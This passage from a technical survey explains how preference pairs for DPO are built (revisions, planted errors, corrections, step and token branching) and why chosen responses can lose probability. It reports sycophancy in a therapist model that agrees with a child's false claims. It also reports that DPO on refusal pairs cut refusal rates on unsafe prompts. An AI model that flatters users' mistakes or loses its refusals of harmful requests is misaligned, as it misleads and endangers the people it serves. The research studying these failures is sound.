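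At least one production pipeline has since used CLAIR. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes small models, with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters, that Liquid AI built to run on phones and laptops. The developers sampled five responses per prompt from the model and had a jury of language models pick the best and the worst. For instruction-following prompts, they then used CLAIR to improve the best response. They trained on about 700,000 conversations with losses that include length-normalised versions of DPO and APO-zero.

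The 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 74.89% on IFEval, slightly above the 73.98% of the larger Qwen3-1.7B. The report credits CLAIR for the model's strong instruction-following results, but doesn't include a comparison without the revisions. The developers also departed from the original procedure by revising the chosen response and pairing it with a different, rejected sample, so the two need not be similar. LFM2's results are therefore evidence that AI revisions can supply good chosen responses, but not that minimally different pairs work.

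*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) examined 200 answers to questions about images that GPT-4V had revised heavily to remove false statements. DPO left the average log-probability of the revised answers almost unchanged. The probability rose clearly only when an additional training stage had first brought the model closer to such answers, and the paper concludes that DPO alone could not do this.

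*P²-DPO* (2026) goes further and argues that DPO can't learn a response that the reference model would never produce, because the implicit reward becomes infinite and the gradient vanishes. This claim is too strong for language models, because their probabilities are never exactly 0 and every pair starts training with the same coefficient on its gradient, however improbable its responses are.

The weaker claim, that DPO moves such responses too little, is sound. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is 100 lower for the revision than for the original response. With beta at 0.1, the two become equally likely only at a margin of 10. But at a margin of 4, the coefficient has already fallen from 0.05 to 0.0018, and the revision is still $e^{60}$ times less likely than the original. CLAIR's models ended up in this position, with implicit rewards that favoured the revisions but higher probabilities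 for the rejected responses.

This gap is the $p_\Delta$ in Huang and Goyal's score, and it is easy to calculate before training. If it is large, the reviser has probably used wording the model is unlikely to produce. A stricter instruction to copy, a reviser closer to the model, or a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the revisions can reduce it.

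## Making pairs by planting an error, correcting one, or branching from a shared beginning

A reviser who tries to improve a whole answer tends to rewrite far more than the mistake. CLAIR, for example, makes a thousand character edits per pair. Other methods focus on the mistake itself by introducing an error at one point in a good answer, correcting only the faulty part of a bad one, or generating two continuations from the same beginning.

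### Planting an error

Someone can plant an error in "The meeting is on Thursday at noon." by changing only the day. Nobody has to search for the mistake afterward. The method also starts from good answers, which are often easier to collect than bad ones with a known fault.

The model might never make the planted mistake itself. If it already gives "Sunday" a probability of only 0.0001, a further tenfold fall would widen the margin but hardly change the model's answers. This may be part of why Jiang and colleagues got worse results from damaging good answers than from improving bad ones.

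Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MuSC*, reduce this danger by damaging the instruction instead of the answer. Their method is for instructions that contain several constraints, such as a length limit and a required tone:

1. The model splits the instruction into separate constraints.
2. A program deletes 30% of them at random, but never the first, which usually sets the task.
3. The model writes one instruction from the full list and another from the shortened list.
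4. The model answers both. Its answer to the full instruction becomes the chosen response, and its answer to the incomplete one becomes the rejected response.

The rejected response is therefore text that the model itself writes, and the method needs no stronger model. But the filters remove only identical answers and instructions with too few or too many constraints. A rejected response that happens to satisfy the deleted constraints stays in the data. The answers can also differ in many places unrelated to the constraints.

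With 2,000 instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from satisfying every constraint in 24% to 30% of the instructions in the CFBench benchmark, as judged by GPT-4o. Qwen2-7B-Instruct went from 36% to 44%. When the models judged their own samples instead, they reached only 27% and 37%.

Huang and colleagues also tried replacing constraints instead of deleting them. The table shows the share of CFBench instructions with every constraint satisfied, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

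| Change to the constraints | Llama, CFBench | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2, CFBench | Qwen2, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24% | 21.07% | 36% | 15.53% |
| Deleted | 34% | 23.43% | 43% | 19.31% |
| Replaced with unrelated ones | 28% | 20.48% | 39% | 19.05% |
| Replaced with their opposites | 28% | 18.94% | 37% | 17.82% |

Huang and colleagues suspect that the replacements produced rejected answers too far from the original instruction. The CFBench gaps are uncertain, since the paper elsewhere gives both 30% and 34% for what appears to be the same model. But the AlpacaEval results show the same pattern, and training with opposites left Llama worse than it was before.

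The method also weights tokens by comparing the model's uncertainty at each position under the full instruction and the incomplete one. If uncertainty is low under the full instruction but not under the incomplete one, the position probably depends on a deleted constraint, so a rejected token there counts for up to twice as much. In one of two settings, Llama solved 97 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval before training, 93 after training without these weights, and 102 after training with them.

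Step-Controlled DPO plants errors at chosen points in mathematical reasoning. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists it among the methods that assign credit to individual steps more precisely.

### Damaging and repairing the same kind of reply

In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) combine planting errors with correcting them. Their models play the therapist in Chinese dialogues for autistic children. The aim is to reduce sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a child's mistake or following the child off the subject. In one test dialogue, the child says excavators have wings, and the model agrees.

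To make the pairs, GPT-4.1 inserts a false or evasive reply from the child into a real dialogue, and the therapist model answers it. GPT-4.1 then judges the answer and corrects it if it is sycophantic or worsens it if it is sound, changing as little as possible. One answer in each pair therefore comes from the therapist model. An expert removed about 9% of the pairs, leaving 912 for training.

These replies are about 13 to 17 characters long, so even a small edit changes much of the text. The average similarity within a training pair was 37%.

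The TD-DPO loss gives tokens in the rejected reply a weight of 2 if they differ from the chosen reply and 0.5 if they don't. Tokens in the chosen reply keep their ordinary weights. The loss therefore lowers the probability of a shared beginning only half as strongly as it raises it, so the model gets some direct training on that beginning, as with APO-zero.

These are the shares of non-sycophantic replies from Qwen2.5-7B on 182 test prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

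| Training | Non-sycophantic replies |
|---|---|
| Starting model, fine-tuned on therapy dialogues | 58.24% |
| Further fine-tuning on the chosen replies | 68.12% |
| DPO | 86.81% |
| Weights on the chosen reply only | 80.77% |
| Shared tokens ignored in both replies | 87.91% |
| Weights on both replies | 90.11% |
| Weights on the rejected reply only (TD-DPO) | 92.31% |

TD-DPO led DPO by only ten replies, but it also led by 9 to 10 points on two other base models. The models differ more clearly in how they write. After DPO, the average reply grew from 9.5 tokens to 17.8, and in the excavator dialogue the model kept repeating "What type of machine is it?" After TD-DPO, replies averaged 7.8 tokens.

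When Lai, Lai and colleagues stopped asking GPT-4.1 for minimal edits, the similarity within pairs fell to 22%. DPO then produced five fewer non-sycophantic replies, TD-DPO produced eight fewer, and six other preference losses also did worse. But more similar pairs did not always give better results. Pairs edited by Qwen2.5-32B were the most similar, at 43%, yet TD-DPO scored 85.71% with them, its lowest score across the three editors tested.

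The study doesn't show whether planted errors work as well as real ones, because training mixed the two. The therapist model was sycophantic on about 42% of the test prompts. If the training prompts were similar, more than half of the pairs contained planted errors.

### Correcting a mistake the model has made

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct false statements in a model's descriptions of images, and used a loss that gave the corrected segments extra weight. They reported that the model's descriptions, especially long ones, became more trustworthy without becoming less helpful. Correcting descriptions by hand is slow and expensive, and they hoped to get such judgements from models once the models became reliable enough.

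Tests can replace annotators when the output is a computer program. In *IterPref*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write programming tasks, solutions and tests. If a solution failed its tests, GPT-4o was given the error message and tried again, for up to five rounds. The share of passing solutions rose from 36.7% at the first attempt to 67.5%. Only the 31% that failed at first and later passed supply pairs, since a pair needs both a failing and a passing version.

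The passing version becomes the chosen response, and a randomly picked earlier version becomes the rejected one. A program then compares the two line by line and marks the lines that differ. In the paper's example, the faulty version of a sample variance function divides by the number of values instead of that number minus one. Filters removed pairs that differed only in comments, formatting or variable names, and pairs with more than 20 faulty lines. This cut 104,000 examples to 59,302 pairs.

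Their loss is the ordinary DPO loss, except that in the rejected program it counts only the tokens on differing lines. It still counts every token of the chosen program, so it raises the probability of shared lines without also lowering it. This makes the method partly supervised fine-tuning on correct programs.

The table gives average accuracy on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. The losses for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had no earlier instruction training, also include a fine-tuning term on the chosen program.

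| Training | CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 63.6% |
| Ordinary preference loss on the same pairs | 75.5% | 63.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the repaired programs alone | 80.8% | 80.4% |
| Shared lines masked in the rejected program | 82.2% | 81.9% |
| The same, plus one or two neighbouring lines | 76.4% | 79.5% |

The ordinary loss made both models slightly worse, even though the pairs isolate the mistake well. Masking fixed this, but imitating the repaired programs, without any rejected responses, was enough to get most of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, imitation alone gave 16.8 of the 18.3 points gained, and contrasting the repaired programs with rejected ones added only about 1.5.

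Masking has to leave the chosen program intact. When Wu and colleagues masked the shared lines in both the chosen and rejected programs, the models lost the ability to write complete programs. The same change lowered TD-DPO's score by only about four points, perhaps because its replies are a few words long and it was trained lightly.

Making a pair takes an estimated 10.4 calls to GPT-4o, whereas Code-Optimise, an earlier method that builds pairs from separately sampled programs, generates and tests about 100 solutions per task. However, the bugs come from GPT-4o, so they may differ from those a smaller model would make. GPT-4o also writes the tests, and if they miss a bug in the program labeled correct, training on the pair teaches the model that bug.

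Researchers have since applied correction to agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, a method that intervenes on individual steps to find the one responsible for a failure. CausalFlow then pairs that step with a checked correction.

### Branching at the first wrong step

If two responses begin with the same text, moving that text into the prompt doesn't change the DPO loss. The pair then contains only the two continuations.

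Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, branch from a shared beginning in mathematics, where a wrong solution often begins correctly. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and GPT-4 or a person finds the first incorrect step in each wrong solution. The model then tries again several times from the steps before it. The chosen response is the first new step of an attempt that reaches the right answer, and the rejected response is the incorrect step. Later steps in both solutions are left out of the loss.

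In one example, the model correctly reduces a problem to finding the remainder when −2505 is divided by 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30, but the result should be 15. The chosen step divides, finds a remainder of −9, and adds 12 to get 3. Both approaches are sensible, but DPO penalises the rejected one along with its arithmetic error. The first wrong step has far fewer tokens than a full solution, but some of them still aren't part of the error.

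The model writes its own corrections, so they are text it could plausibly produce. Lai, Tian and colleagues found these corrections more effective than ones written by people or GPT-4, which tend to have much lower probabilities under the reference model.

With about 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 training steps, the gains were modest and generally larger for bigger models:

| Starting model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
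|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 54.8% | 55.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 56.9% | 59.5% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 61.7% | 64.7% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4% | 70.8% | 92.4% | 94.0% |

MATH has 5,000 test problems, so the standard error of each score is about 0.7 points. The three-point gain is convincing, but the one-point gain is less so.

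This procedure can go wrong if GPT-4 picks the wrong step, or if a flawed step still leads to the right answer and so passes the answer check. Lai, Tian and colleagues therefore allow for a second check of the chosen steps by GPT-4 or a person.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that this method ignores every step except the first wrong one and depends on GPT-4 or people to find it. They train a separate model to score every step and use all the scores in the loss. *CPL* (2024) acknowledges that first-error pairs may give more accurate preferences but argues that they explore too few of the possible solutions, and instead builds estimated advantages into the DPO loss.

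*GPO* (2025) gives some theory for choosing steps by advantage. If both continuations come from the reference model and the one with the higher advantage is always chosen, the best policy under step-level DPO also solves a reinforcement learning problem that weights each step by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the step's advantage. In one comparison, a DPO version of the paper's method beat ordinary DPO on all seven tests, by 1.05 to 6.67 points.

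### Branching at a single token

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, takes branching down to one token. Its method, pivotal token search, looks for tokens that sharply change the model's chance of reaching a correct answer:

1. Take a complete solution and estimate the chance of success at the start and end of a segment, by sampling many continuations from each point and checking their answers.
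2. If the two estimates differ by less than a threshold, drop the segment. Otherwise, split it in half and examine each half.
3. Keep any single token that changes the chance of success by at least the threshold.
4. Make everything before that token the prompt. Pair a token that raises the chance of success with one that lowers it.

Halving cuts the sampling for a 400-token solution with one pivotal token from 401 estimates to about 11, but it can miss pivotal tokens. If the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.8 within a segment and then falls back to 0.5, the estimates at the two ends match, so the search doesn't divide that segment further.

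An example in the report shows why the label on a complete solution can mislead. GPT-4o had a 31% chance of solving a problem. Partway through one solution, it wrote "negative", which made success likely, and later "(a)", which lowered that chance. Ordinary DPO with this solution as the chosen response would reward both tokens. It would reinforce "(a)" especially strongly, because the model had given it a probability of only 0.12.

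Pivotal tokens need not be mistakes. In an algebra example, the model could cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but the model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied. The pairs therefore teach a model to choose methods it can carry out reliably, and they may not suit a different model.

### How many continuations are enough

Suppose the model's chance of success is 0.60 when it must choose a method. The chance rises to 0.85 if the next token starts cross-multiplication and falls to 0.25 if it starts the other method. With a threshold of 0.2, both tokens are pivotal, and they form a pair in which DPO acts on a single position. If these are the only two possible tokens, the model chooses cross-multiplication 58.3% of the time, because 0.583 × 0.85 + 0.417 × 0.25 = 0.60.

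In practice, these chances are estimates from samples. To detect a difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ four times out of five, using an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of continuations needed at each point is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

To show that a change is larger than the threshold, and not just larger than 0, subtract 0.2 from the difference before squaring it.

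| What the samples must show | Continuations at each point |
|---|---|
| 0.85 is higher than 0.25 | 7 |
| 0.25 is lower than 0.60 | 28 |
| 0.85 is higher than 0.60 | 47 |
| The fall from 0.60 to 0.25 exceeds 0.2 | about 150 |
| The rise from 0.60 to 0.85 exceeds 0.2 | about 1,150 |

The formula is rough for very small samples, so ten would be safer than seven. A preference pair only requires ranking the two tokens, which takes few samples. Confirming that each token is pivotal by itself is much harder.

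Small samples also make some tokens look pivotal when they aren't. If a token leaves the chance of success at exactly 0.5, two estimates from 20 continuations each will differ by 0.2 or more about 27% of the time. With 50 continuations each, this happens about 6% of the time. The report says that its search finds only pivotal tokens, which is true only if the estimates are accurate. For the GPT-4o illustration, the developers sampled 529 continuations after every token, which makes such an error very unlikely.

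Later work often uses fewer completions. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a version of Step-DPO that bases its step labels on at least eight completions. Eight completions can usually distinguish a success rate of 0.85 from one of 0.25, but not from one of 0.60.

### What pivotal tokens added to Phi-4

The developers kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions. They ended up with about 250,000 pairs, including a small amount of safety data. Just over half of the pairs came from multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess counts as success. A second round of DPO used about 850,000 pairs of full-length responses, with GPT-4o as the judge.

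| Benchmark | Before DPO | Pivotal tokens only | Full-length pairs only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Training on single tokens clearly worked, since it produced nearly all of the gain on MATH and even raised the score on Arena-Hard, which tests complete answers. The comparison between the two kinds of pair is less conclusive because they also differ in prompts, number and source of the labels. A fairer test would train on full-length correct and incorrect solutions to the same questions.

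The search also needs answers that a program can check, which rules out most open-ended writing. Planting or correcting an error is easier for those tasks.

| Method | Source of the error | Who or what finds it | What the responses share | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete constraints from an instruction | The model's answer to the incomplete instruction | No search needed, since the deleted constraints are known | The task, but not necessarily any wording | The rejected answer satisfies the deleted constraints anyway |
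| Damage a good reply | A language model acting as editor | The editor | Whatever the editor copies | The trained model would never make that mistake |
| Correct by hand | The model's own output | Annotators | The uncorrected text | High cost and few pairs |
| Debug a program | An earlier version that failed | Tests and a line-by-line comparison | The unchanged lines | Tests miss bugs, or the bugs are another model's |
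| Branch at the first wrong step | The model's own solution | GPT-4 or a person | All earlier steps | The wrong step gets the blame, or a flawed step reaches the right answer |
| Branch at a pivotal token | The model's own choice of token | Sampled continuations and an answer checker | Everything before the token | Too few samples, lucky guesses or missed tokens |

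## When the two responses are too alike

Planting an error, correcting one and branching from a shared beginning are all meant to produce pairs of nearly identical responses. Training on such pairs with DPO can make the chosen response less likely, even as the margin grows and the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

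The chosen response can also become less likely when the pairs are less similar. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, trained for 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected ones fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6, so the run would have looked successful to anyone who tracked only the gap, even though a typical chosen response had become about $e^{61}$ times less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, the probability lost by the chosen and rejected responses goes to text that nobody labelled.

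### One training step on one pair

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace the fall to what they call gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A step of size $\eta$ on the DPO loss moves the parameters by $C(g_w-g_l)$, where $C=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. For a small step, each log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

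$$\delta_w \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\right), \qquad \delta_l \approx C\left(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

The change in each response's log-probability therefore also depends on the other response's gradient. Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. The chosen log-probability then changes by $(4-5)C=-C$ and the rejected one by $(5-9)C=-4C$. Both fall, and the gap grows by $3C$. A small step can't shrink the gap, because the two changes differ by $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative.

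If the norms are swapped, the changes are +4 and +1, so both responses become more likely. This is the worse outcome if training is meant to stop the model from writing the rejected response.

The chosen response's probability falls when the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$. In the example, the cosine is 0.83 and the ratio is 0.67, so the probability falls. If the two gradients had equal norms, the chosen response could not become less likely, nor the rejected one more likely, however similar the gradients were. But Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient.

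### Before, at and after the difference

To see which tokens are responsible, Yuan and colleagues start with single-token responses. They assume that training changes only the network's last layer, which turns a hidden state $h$ (the vector computed from the text so far) into logits. They also assume that the model gives each of $M$ tokens, including both answers, probability $1/M$. The inner product of the gradients is then $-\|h\|^2/M$, and their squared norms are equal. The chosen token's log-probability rises by $\|h\|^2$ and the rejected token's falls by the same amount, again in units of $C$.

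When the responses begin with identical tokens and differ only at the last one, the chosen last token still becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, but the same may not be true of the whole responses. The shared tokens drop out of the update, as in the weekday pair, but their probabilities can still change because they depend on the same parameters. If $a$ is the summed gradient of the shared tokens and $d$ is the difference between the two last-token gradients, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by $\|h\|^2 + a\cdot d$ and that of the rejected one by $-\|h\|^2 + a\cdot d$. Both move in the same direction when $|a\cdot d| > \|h\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues expect this to happen more often when the shared beginning is long.

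For a difference in the middle of a response, they switch to a simpler model, which has adjustable logits at each position and no network behind them. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the probabilities of the actual token after the chosen and the rejected beginning, and let $q_w(v)$ and $q_l(v)$ be those of every other token $v$. The changes in the chosen response are:

| Position | Change in the chosen token's log-probability, in units of $C$ |
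|---|---|
| Before the difference | 0 |
| At the difference | 1 + (probability of the rejected token) − (probability of the chosen token) |
| After the difference | $(1-p_w)(p_l-p_w)-\sum_v q_w(v)\,[q_l(v)-q_w(v)]$ |

In the weekday pair, "Thursday" had a probability of 0.5 and "Tuesday" 0.3, so "Thursday" gains 0.8. The next word, "at", had a probability of 0.9 after "Thursday" and 0.8 after "Tuesday". If a single alternative has all the remaining probability, "at" loses 0.02, and it would take more than 40 such tokens to outweigh the gain. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3 instead, each token would lose 0.24, and four would outweigh it. A long shared ending is therefore most harmful when the error makes the tokens after it much less likely.

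The last row of the table relies on two assumptions. The first, from earlier work by Pal and colleagues, is that the shared token is at least as probable after the correct beginning as after the wrong one, and that every other token is no more probable. If these inequalities were reversed, the formula would give an increase. The second is that the logits at the same position in the two responses are the same parameters. If they were entirely separate, the chosen tokens after the difference could only gain probability. A real network is somewhere in between, since it uses shared weights to compute different hidden states for the two contexts.

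Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both continued with "sentiment", the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of the identical tokens were nearly parallel.

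This supports the predicted pattern but not the exact threshold. The authors report that the chosen response's probability fell in both cases with a shared ending, even though the condition for a fall did not hold in either. They suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose.

### Reweighting the two responses

Other preference losses give the two gradients different weights, $d_w$ and $d_l$. In the numerical example, the chosen response becomes more likely if $d_w/d_l$ is above 1.25, and the rejected one becomes less likely if it is below 1.8, so any ratio between those values does both. DPO's ratio is always 1. Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its norm, which gives a ratio of 1.5 here. For small steps, this never makes the chosen response less likely or the rejected one more likely.

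A more common fix is to add a supervised term, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response, with a weight $\alpha$. This raises $d_w$ by $\alpha$ and leaves $d_l$ unchanged. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out that with the common settings of 0.1 for beta and 1 for $\alpha$, the supervised part is at least ten times as large as DPO's part. At the start of training, the ratio of $d_w$ to $d_l$ is 21. In the example, the rejected response would then rise faster than the chosen one, so the margin would shrink.

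A starting value between 1.25 and 1.8 would require an $\alpha$ between 0.0125 and 0.04. That $\alpha$ would soon stop being suitable, because DPO's coefficient shrinks as the margin grows while $\alpha$ stays fixed. Cho and colleagues also find the method sensitive to $\alpha$, with small values failing to fix DPO's problem and large values moving the policy far from the reference model.

DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Halving the chosen response's probability and dividing the rejected one's by 100 adds 3.9 to the difference, while doubling the chosen response's probability and leaving the rejected one's unchanged adds only 0.7. DPO can therefore approach its minimum loss just by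 driving the rejected response's probability towards zero. The same is true of DPOP, Pal and colleagues' variant, which adds a penalty when the chosen response drops below its reference probability.

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, a loss that replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This limits how much suppressing the rejected response can reduce the loss. They prove that, for a dataset of one pair whose loss never rises, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ times its reference probability. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) continues work on such losses, looking for conditions that keep DPO tractable and stable.

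### Masking the tokens that match

If identical tokens after the difference cause the fall, a loss could ignore them. Yuan and colleagues sketch one that learns which tokens to keep. Each token gets a score $u_t$, and its log-ratio counts only if the score reaches a threshold $r$:

$$-\log\sigma\Bigl(\sum_t \mathbb{1}[u^w_t\ge r]\,\ell^w_t-\sum_t \mathbb{1}[u^l_t\ge r]\,\ell^l_t\Bigr)+\kappa\,(\text{number of tokens kept})$$

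Here $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of one token, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for keeping a token. An all-or-nothing mask gives no useful gradient, so a steep logistic function replaces it. In the weekday pair, the ideal mask would keep "Thursday" and "Tuesday" and drop everything else.

They offer this as a possible but untested design, and it may not work well. Because the scores are trained to lower the preference loss, the mask may keep whatever separates the responses most easily, such as a recurring stylistic habit, and drop a subtle error. Using masks on both responses can also mask too much, as it did with Wu and colleagues' debugging pairs.

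### Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never"

Razin and colleagues found that pairs of single tokens are not safe, although Yuan and colleagues' analysis implies they should be. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the probability of the chosen word at the start and at its lowest point, averaged over ten such runs.

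| Model | Chosen / rejected | Start | Lowest | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" / "Never" | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" / "Never" | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" / "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" / "No" | 0.99 | 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |

The large change in the last row is harmless because the probability moved to other ways of writing the same word. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers, as when a model trained to say "No" starts saying "Yes". In these experiments, catastrophic displacement tended to happen when the chosen and rejected words were close in meaning.

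The conflict with Yuan and colleagues' result disappears once the hidden state can change, because their one-token analysis holds it fixed. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, the hidden state is trainable, and DPO pushes it along the difference between the two words' output vectors. The last layer computes each word's logit by comparing its output vector with the hidden state.

Suppose these vectors have two coordinates, one for disagreement and one for emphasis: "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (2, 2) and "Yes" is (−2, −1). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −2). Moving the hidden state by that amount changes the logit of "Never" by −4, that of "No" by 0 and that of "Yes" by +2. The disagreement that the two answers share has cancelled, and only the lack of emphasis remains, which happens to suit "Yes" better than "No". Once "Never" has little probability left to lose, the gains of "Yes" come at the expense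 of "No". (Changes to the output vectors themselves still favour "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.)

### Measuring similarity in hidden states

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden states, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES}=\Bigl\langle \sum_{k}h^w_k,\;\sum_{k'}h^l_{k'}\Bigr\rangle-\Bigl\|\sum_{k}h^w_k\Bigr\|^2$$

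Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h^l_{k'}$ is its counterpart in the rejected one. The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, an inner product minus the squared norm of the chosen side, but with hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall. The full theory multiplies each pair of hidden states by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. Most of these coefficients turned out to be positive, so CHES sets them all to 1.

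Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset. To test the score, Razin and colleagues took five groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a model on each group. In all three models they tried, groups with higher scores led to larger drops in the probability of the chosen responses. Those responses became much less likely after training on the highest-scoring pairs, but more likely after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance wasn't a useful predictor of these changes, since the chosen responses nearly always became more likely when the groups were sorted that way.

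CHES depends heavily on length. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a chosen response of 8 tokens and a rejected one of 12 would score 8 × 12 − 64 = 32, while swapping them would give −48. Real hidden states are not identical, but over 99% of their inner products in Llama-3-8B were positive, and high-scoring pairs often had the longer response on the rejected side. Filtering by the raw score therefore favours long chosen responses. Razin and colleagues filtered with a length-normalised version.

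### How training on refusals produced fewer refusals

Their most worrying result concerns safety training. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, they sampled two responses from the model to be trained. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred over a non-refusal. When both responses had the same label, the reward model PairRM chose between them.

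The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the prompts produced ties in which both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on test prompts were similar.

Adding a supervised term on the chosen responses prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.

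The pairs with high CHES scores were mainly those with two refusals or two harmful answers, and training on either kind alone also lowered refusal rates. A simpler rule, keeping only the pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, would remove many of the same pairs. This rule doesn't require hidden states, but someone has to know which distinction matters. CHES is more useful when nobody can sort the responses into such clear categories.

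Filtering can also waste data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that a pair unsuited to a margin-based loss may still contain useful local information.

### Why chosen responses fall on average

The 2024 paper that derived DPO token by token argues that a fall is to be expected under a common practice, which is to fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before running DPO. It applies the earlier result about the reference model's average next token to whole responses:

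$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\le 0$$

If fine-tuning has made the reference model write like the chosen responses, their average implicit reward must fall as soon as the policy changes. Suppose the chosen answer is "Thursday at noon" 60% of the time and "On Thursday at 12" 40% of the time, and the reference model produces them at the same rates. If training changes the rates to 80% and 20%, the log-probability of the first answer rises by 0.288 and that of the second falls by 0.693. Weighted by the original shares, the average falls by 0.105, although both answers are right and one has become more likely.

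In the paper's experiments on Reddit summaries, the rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses declined when fine-tuning came first. Without fine-tuning, the rewards showed little trend, and the chosen responses' rewards stayed above 0.

The argument does not apply to individual pairs, and it holds only if the reference model would itself produce the chosen responses in the same proportions, which may not be true of revisions by a stronger model. It also cannot fully explain displacement, since Razin and colleagues saw it in base models without the initial fine-tuning.

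| Explanation | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient entanglement | One small step on one pair, and which tokens fall | Long runs, and which other responses gain |
| Hidden-state similarity | Which pairs cause the largest falls, and which single words gain | Which long responses gain |
| Expected likelihood | The average fall after fine-tuning on chosen responses | Individual pairs, and references without that fine-tuning |

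All three explanations can apply to a single run. Only the first two are reasons to change the pairs, because the third, an expected fall in the average, doesn't indicate bad data.

### Why similar pairs can also help

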